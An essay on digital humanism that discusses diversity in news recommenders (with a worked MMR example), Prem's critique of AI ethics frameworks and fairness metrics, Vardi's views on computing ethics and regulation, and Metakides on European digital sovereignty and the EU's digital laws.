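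Ouhbi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Digital humanism in requirements engineering for healthcare solutions in the age of AI*, looked for the principles of digital humanism, as summarised by Erich Prem, in two existing frameworks, one for human-centred AI in general and one for medical AI. The principle that machines are not people translates quite well into requirements that users can understand and contest a system's output and that a human remains accountable. But neither framework explicitly covers environmental sustainability, and both neglect democratic participation. These gaps are predictable, because developers gather requirements from the people who will use a system, who have little reason to raise environmental or democratic concerns.

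### How a recommender narrows the news

In recommender systems, Julia Neidhardt's field, a human value can end up as a single number in a formula. A news recommender starts with a pool of candidate articles. On the Dutch site NU.nl, the pool is the 150 to 300 articles from the past 24 hours, according to *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026). The system then scores each article by its estimated relevance to a particular reader. It can compare the article with those the reader has already opened, or look at what readers with similar habits have opened. It sorts the articles by score, shows the top few and records the clicks, which influence later scores.

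If the developers care only about clicks, this loop can narrow what people see. Suppose a reader opens two stories about migration in one week. The system shows more stories on the subject, the reader opens some, and the score for migration rises again. Other subjects move down the list, so the system gets little evidence that the reader might like them. The activist Eli Pariser called the result a "filter bubble".

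The evidence for filter bubbles is mixed. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025) notes that research has challenged the assumption that recommendation algorithms mainly create uniform opinion environments, and that it is still unclear whether ideological filtering causes polarisation. In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a major Norwegian news site that mixes editors' choices with an algorithm's. The mixture made the content more diverse and reduced the bias towards popular articles. That makes sense if the alternative is one front page for everybody, but it is little evidence about how a feed without editors would perform.

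Neidhardt's group studies what recommenders should aim for besides accurate prediction. In *Like a Skilled DJ*, an earlier study of experts' views, Kolb, Nalis and Neidhardt pointed out that the most precise prediction may not be the recommendation that satisfies a reader best. In *Bridging Preferences* (2025), they used 168 news articles to compare what journalists and prospective readers regard as ideal recommendations. Participants ranked the articles by best-worst scaling, repeatedly picking the best and the worst item from a small set. The researchers also ranked the articles with BM-25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

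The journalists, the readers and the formula ranked the articles in similar ways, so a fairly simple formula can come close to human judgement about which article fits, at least when people are labelling articles for a study rather than choosing what to read. Preferences varied more on measures beyond accuracy, such as diversity, and better predictive accuracy would not resolve those differences.

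### Five stories and one number

A common way to add variety is Maximal Marginal Relevance, a method that builds the list one article at a time. At each step it picks the article with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to items already chosen

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Here "similarity" means the article's similarity to whichever chosen article it resembles most.

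In this example with invented numbers, a reader follows migration closely. The five candidate stories cover an asylum vote (relevance 0.95), new border checks (0.90), a minister defending both (0.85), hospital waiting lists (0.65) and a new telescope (0.30). The vote and border checks stories have a similarity of 0.6. The minister story has a similarity of 0.8 to the vote story and 0.9 to the border checks story. The hospital story has a similarity of 0.3 to each migration story, and the telescope story has a similarity of 0.1 to every other story.

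| λ | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Vote | Border | Minister | Hospital | Telescope |
| 0.7 | Vote | Border | Hospital | Minister | Telescope |
| 0.5 | Vote | Hospital | Border | Telescope | Minister |
| 0.2 | Vote | Telescope | Hospital | Border | Minister |

The story about the vote always ranks first, because no story has been selected yet for it to resemble. At λ = 0.7, the minister story scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 and the hospital story scores 0.7 × 0.65 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.365, so the hospital story takes third place despite its lower relevance. If the page has room for three stories, the reader sees three about migration at λ = 1, two at 0.7 or 0.5, and one at 0.2, where the telescope story replaces the one about border checks even though it interests this reader least.

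Verachtert and colleagues tested a related method on NU.nl for two weeks. It starts with the most relevant articles and repeatedly removes the one most similar to the rest. The version that compared articles using BERT, a language model, made the lists more varied and raised the share of recommendations that people clicked. In a follow-up study, users also rated its recommendations as more relevant. Two of the three researchers work for DPG Media, NU.nl's publisher, and the most prominent slots they tested came below eight stories chosen by editors, so readers already had some variety. Still, the test ran on a large live site, and its results count against the idea that a publisher must choose between diversity and its audience.

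### Who chooses λ

The company that runs a recommender normally chooses λ, and in practice an engineer may make that choice from test results. Tests can show which λ brings the most clicks, but not whether those clicks matter more than readers hearing about hospital waiting lists.

In *Balancing Needs and Values*, Van Es and Nguyen (2026) study how different groups negotiate what they want from NU.nl, a leading Dutch news platform, and which values end up in its design. The editors worried that personalisation would narrow the range of topics, and they ruled out a version in which one broad subject could still dominate a reader's list. Neidhardt and nine other researchers argue in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) that developers can't judge a system that affects several groups by its overall usefulness to one of them. They want evaluations to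 assess the quality of recommendations across these groups. That would reveal who loses when λ changes, but somebody would still have to decide whose loss matters most.

The measure of similarity involves a choice of values too. Two articles that take opposite sides on the asylum vote may share most of their words, so a system that compares texts could treat the second as a repetition. Lowering λ would then give readers more topics but fewer opinions on each, and the reverse might well be better for a democracy. The company could respect readers' autonomy by letting them set λ, but many would never change the company's default.

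At NU.nl, what the editors wanted happened to be good for the click rate too. When the two conflict, an engineer who lowers λ costs the employer money, and the employer can raise λ again. Moshe Vardi's objection that the problem is one of policy, not of engineers' ethics, is strongest in such cases.

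## Erich Prem, Moshe Vardi and George Metakides: ethics tools, law and European policy

An engineer who has to choose λ can consult an AI ethics framework, a set of principles, such as fairness or transparency, that AI systems or their makers should follow. Prem (2023) argues in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools* that such frameworks are good for identifying problems but much less useful for deciding what to build.

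### From principles to tools

Prem started from a survey by Morley and colleagues, who had collected 106 papers, standards, software packages and websites. They had focused on the ethical issues, so Prem sorted the same material by the kind of help it offers. He counted 137 approaches in seven groups, ranging from introductory overviews to audits of finished systems. Algorithms and software made up 39% of the approaches. More than half dealt with just privacy, fairness or explainability, and only a few mentioned democratic control.

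Prem suggests that engineers work on whatever looks like a property of the system itself. They can adjust a classifier, but no software library will fix the hidden labour of the people who label its data. He also divided AI development into nine steps, from the business case to monitoring a system in use, and found a clear lack of tools for monitoring, a serious gap because many harms appear only after release. His material predates ChatGPT. He also recorded the claims made for each approach without testing them, so his percentages show what people have proposed rather than what works.

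Ethical principles give developers little guidance because they come without context. Medical ethics relies on principles too, but doctors also document and discuss how they apply them, which software engineers rarely do. Most frameworks don't rank their principles, although a medical system may have to weigh a patient's benefit against privacy. The frameworks also tend to be written as if a few designers controlled the software. Prem objects, much as Lee does, that modern systems are built from large amounts of existing code and the work of hundreds of programmers.

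### What a fairness tool can't settle

Suppose a framework requires a bank to avoid unfair bias in lending. The bank's developers can't program this until someone turns "unfair" into a formula. They can't avoid choosing a definition of fairness because, as Prem points out, a running system nearly always applies one, even if nobody wrote it down.

In an example with invented numbers, the bank receives 100 applications from each of two districts. In the first district 60 applicants would repay, and in the second 30 would. With a perfect predictor, the bank could approve exactly these 90 people, but the approval rates would be 60% and 30%. To make the rates equal with the same number of loans, it would have to approve 45 people in each district. It would then turn away 15 reliable applicants in the first district and lend to 15 people in the second who would default.

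Prem lists twelve algorithmic methods for fairness. Such a method can enforce either rule, but somebody has to choose the rule. It also can't show whether past discrimination explains why fewer people in the second district can repay the bank. Prem concludes that fairness at this level is "a social and, hence, a political question".

Ethics tools are also only useful if an employer is willing to use them. Rumman Chowdhury led a team at Twitter that studied algorithmic bias and toxic language, and lost the team after Elon Musk took over the company. APA-OTS reports that at the June 2026 conference in Vienna, Chowdhury called Musk's Twitter a lesson that self-regulation by technology companies doesn't work. One company isn't enough to prove that in general, but the case shows how easily a new owner can drop ethics work.

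Prem wants AI developers to collect and publish good practice for typical applications, as doctors do, and to combine this with audits, labels and regulation. He also calls coaching and consulting "an essential tool", and discloses in the paper that he is a consultant.

### Prem's post-humanism

In *Principles of digital humanism*, Prem (2024) reduces the movement's ideas to five principles: digital technology changes people's lives; it must protect people and the environment; it should strengthen democracy; people can shape it; and machines are not people.

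In the paper, Prem also responds to critics who regard humanism as a white, male and colonial project that neglects animals and the environment, and he accepts much of their criticism. Traditional humanists looked for the essence of the human in features such as reason or language, and often had a European academic man in mind. Prem prefers *humanitas*, Latin for humanity in the sense of kindness, which emphasises how people treat one another and how developers care for the people their systems affect. He also criticises computer scientists for concentrating on the individual user and neglecting society. He still upholds human dignity, autonomy and a firm distinction between people and machines.

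Prem calls digital humanism "a type of critical post-humanism". He rejects the belief that a super-AI will make humans obsolete, so he doesn't mean post-humanism in that sense. "Self-critical humanism" would still be a better name, because he gives up the idea of a fixed human essence but treats humans as separate and central, which post-humanists don't. Even his environmental principle is about keeping the environment "liveable", presumably for people.

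His distinction between people and machines is also hard to defend on these terms. Prem admits to a paradox, since computing models practically everything, including living beings, with numbers and rules, while digital humanists give people a special status. If he no longer wants to define people by their features, he needs another reason to deny machines that status. He leaves this largely to future research.

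Prem's answer to Lee is more convincing. He argues that people can have some control over technology without having full control. He cites Lee's own comparison with the natural environment, which people shape through farming and breeding without fully controlling how it evolves. His 2026 slogan, "technology is not fate", restates this. But he concedes something to Lee when he warns about convenience, which according to News.at could also leave people mentally "somewhat thinner". The warning implies that technology's path depends on what users accept.

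Prem acknowledges that digital humanists have proposed few alternative technologies, and that companies that adopt the idea tend to reduce it to user-friendly interfaces, leaving out limits on their own power. He coordinates the European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT), an EU project aimed at companies as well as researchers and politicians. According to APA-OTS, it aims to make progress towards responsible digitalisation visible and measurable, and to strengthen investment in trustworthy technology.

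According to Prem's own review, engineers built tools mostly for problems they could express in code. Companies may likewise report whatever is easiest to measure, so a firm could score well on accessibility while lobbying against competition law.

### Vardi changes his mind

If fairness is a political question, professional ethics can't settle it alone. Vardi (2019) made a similar case in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, a few months before the Vienna workshop. He was responding to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. Newspapers declared an ethics crisis, and universities hurried to launch ethics courses.

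Vardi doubted that a lack of ethics was the problem or that ethics training was the solution. Car crashes kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has fallen for a century because of safer cars and roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers. Internet companies make enormous profits by collecting personal data for advertising, a business model that the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism". Vardi thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give up a profitable, legal business. He didn't dismiss ethics altogether. People ban the trade in human organs because they find it repugnant, but they need a law to enforce the ban.

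The analogy is good on who has to act, but it makes the task look easier than it is. Manipulation and lost privacy are much harder to measure than car crashes, so legislators will be slower to learn which rules work. Even car regulation was slow. In lecture slides from July 2026, hosted by TU Wien Informatics, Metakides lists safety measures from brake lights in the 1910s to seat belts in the 1970s, and says the industry lobbied against all of them. By his dates, seat belts came more than sixty years after the Ford Model T of 1908.

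By March 2022 Vardi was calling surveillance capitalism legal but unethical. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, he questioned how his professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), deals with companies that practise it. Anyone who nominates a candidate for an ACM award must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has not violated the society's code of ethics. Yet Google supports the million-dollar prize for the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour. Vardi asked how the society should apply this rule to people who lead such companies.

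Around the end of 2024, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi withdrew his 2019 view that computing had no ethics crisis. He still wants laws, but he now thinks there is a crisis because most people at the largest technology companies don't seem to ask whether their work supports the public good. He writes that most readers would agree it's unethical to work for Big Tobacco. When the question is about Big Tech, he answers "It depends." His example is Uber under Travis Kalanick, where many employees knew about the misconduct and stayed.

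The view that companies need laws is compatible with the view that their employees need consciences. But Vardi offers little evidence that employees avoid hard questions, and his 2022 column contains some evidence against it. In 2020 Google's managers asked Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Many employees called this unprecedented censorship. Gebru left in a dispute over the terms, and Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading member of the team. These people asked hard questions but did not prevail, much as one would expect from Vardi's 2019 argument.

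One commenter on Vardi's column accused him of blaming individual workers for systemic problems. Another, who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta, thought people could improve such companies from inside, and feared that attacks on advertising would push more good information behind paywalls. The first objection is more serious. Vardi can fairly answer that people may share responsibility for something they can't fix alone, but an engineer who resigns leaves the business model as it was unless many others resign too. Engineers could do more by supporting regulation. Vardi wrote in 2019 that the industry had lobbied successfully against it for decades, and legislators need experts who will contradict the lobbyists.

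### Efficiency and resilience

Vardi also argues for public action on grounds that don't depend on anybody's ethics. This argument grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, for which the world was unprepared despite years of warnings. He blames the pursuit of economic efficiency, which removed the spare capacity that helps societies absorb shocks. He says computer scientists share this bias toward efficiency because they usually judge algorithms by how little time and memory they use.

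Vardi answers the free-market argument that individual self-interest serves society as a whole by citing the "price of anarchy", a measure Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed in 1999. It compares the worst stable outcome when people each act in their own interest with the best outcome they could have reached together.

In a standard example, drivers choose between two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer do. No driver can save time by switching to the long road, so they all take the short one and need 60 minutes. If half of them took the long road, the others would need only 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45. The price of anarchy is 60 ÷ 45, or about 1.33. In more complex systems it can be arbitrarily high.

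This shows that self-interest can leave people worse off in ordinary conditions. Vardi's comparison with car insurance is more relevant to resilience, which is about coping when things go wrong. Insurance is inefficient for the driver who buys it, and many would go without, so the law requires it. He thinks societies need similar rules for unlikely disasters. However, spare capacity costs money every year, and a government can't work out from his argument how much to pay for.

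Vardi sees the Internet as an example of resilience. Its designers distributed it across many machines and built in redundancy, and it held up when offices and schools moved online in March 2020. Many of the services that now run on it are far more concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for about 65–70% of the European cloud market, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

### Metakides on digital sovereignty

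Metakides sees this dependence as a geopolitical problem. He trained as a mathematical logician and later directed the European research programme ESPRIT, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's *George Metakides*. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to decide about its own digital infrastructure, data and rules. In *A Crucial Decade for European Digital Sovereignty*, his chapter for the 2022 volume, Metakides says Europe should aim for a balanced interdependence, in which anyone who tries to damage others risks damaging themselves. He says digital sovereignty doesn't require Europe to make everything itself.

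He proposed to get there through investment, regulation and a single digital market of 450 million people. The EU had set aside €150 billion of its pandemic recovery fund, and the plans included a European cloud service and doubling Europe's share of world chip production by 2030. Metakides thought timing would be decisive and wanted new money to arrive together with new rules, so that the companies receiving it would be the first to benefit from those rules. He expected the EU to struggle to make quick decisions because its 27 countries have no common foreign and defence policy. He therefore suggested that small groups of countries could go ahead in fields where they are strong, such as quantum computing.

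Europe now has most of the laws Metakides wanted but still depends on foreign infrastructure. He wanted the European cloud to be a top investment priority in the first half of the 2020s, but American firms still dominate Europe's cloud market. Manger and Mishra (2025) report in *Can Europe Build Digital Sovereignty While Safeguarding Its Rights Legacy?* that 80% of Europe's digital infrastructure relies on non-European providers.

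In *Is Digital Regulation Under Attack?*, slides for a panel in April 2025, Metakides calls digital sovereignty without defence sovereignty "an illusion". In the earlier chapter, he wrote that nobody expected a common European defence policy this decade. If both statements are right, Europe can't achieve digital sovereignty by 2030, though he doesn't draw that conclusion.

The economists object that Metakides wants to spend money in the wrong places. Bob Hancké and Angela Garcia Calvo argue in LSE's *Can Europe achieve digital sovereignty?* (2025) that it may make more sense for Europe to invest in future growth areas than in those where it already trails the US and China. Europe trails in cloud services and chips, for example. Metakides partly anticipates this objection when he suggests skipping a generation of technology in some cases. But a lead in quantum computing wouldn't help a hospital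 if its foreign cloud provider cut it off.

How much to spend on each depends on the purpose of sovereignty, and the Bennett School (2025) finds Europe divided on that purpose. Some want sovereignty in order to control foreign suppliers and platforms, while others want it as a basis for innovation and long-term prosperity. Metakides wants both and doesn't say which should take priority when money is short.

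### Who is colonising whom?

Metakides also warns of "data colonialism". TU Wien DIGHUM's *Preventing Data Colonialism without resorting to protectionism* (2021) announces a panel on the subject, and Vitt (2021) names him as its moderator. The announcement uses the term for a situation in which non-European companies, and possibly foreign powers through them, can freely extract and exploit Europeans' data. For example, the US government could use the Cloud Act to access data held by American cloud providers. The announcement also warns that locking data inside European borders would make it much less valuable to anyone.

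Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term more broadly. Their 2019 book, which the Brussels School of Governance's *Resisting Data Colonialism* summarises, describes the extraction of data as the start of a new phase in history, comparable in importance to historic colonialism. *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2022) draws on their work and stresses that capitalism depends on data from the Global South.

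Europe is an odd victim on this account, given its own colonial past. It can also pass laws that bind the companies concerned, which colonies could not do to their rulers. "Dependence" would describe its position more accurately. Metakides hopes that European regulation will become a model for the rest of the world, which some people outside Europe may also find colonial. He could reply that, by his count, more than 120 countries have followed the EU's lead on data protection.

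### Defending Europe's digital laws

Metakides rejects the idea that people must wait and see what technology does to them. In his September 2025 lecture *Digital Humanism for an Enlightened Society*, he recommends "backcasting", in which people describe the future they want, then work backwards to the technologies and policies it requires and the obstacles in the way. His own vision includes breaking up the "Web oligarchs", a remedy that Lee doubts. The method works best when people agree on the future they want, but Metakides tells his listeners to construct their own visions.

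In his July 2026 slides, Metakides calls it a myth that regulation stifles innovation. Vardi says more candidly that regulation is supposed to chill certain kinds of innovation, and that it can encourage others, as car rules did with safety. Metakides also rejects the view that governments should leave young technologies alone. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and that by the time they are known, the technology is hard to change. He proposes regulating both before and after the effects appear, but doesn't explain how in the slides.

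In February 2025 the initiative published an open letter defending three EU laws: the Digital Services Act on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act on the market power of the largest ones, and the AI Act. The letter became a petition, which Prem presented to a European Parliament committee on 16 July. All the political parties there supported it, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*. In its reply, which appears in the European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025), the Commission promised to enforce all three laws and said its commitment to the goals of the AI Act "remains unchanged".

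Two months later the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, describes this "Digital Omnibus on AI" as part of a deregulation agenda and reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had called for a pause in applying the Act. His call is awkward for the petitioners, whose letter demands that the EU implement the Act forcefully and adopt the investment proposals in Draghi's report. They can support his spending plans without sharing his view of regulation, but governments may prefer to adopt both.

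The European Parliament adopted the omnibus in June 2026. It seems to have done less damage than the petitioners might have feared. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic who thinks the Act regulates too much complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. Metakides was more cheerful, and in his July slides he described the prospects for all three laws as "good!"
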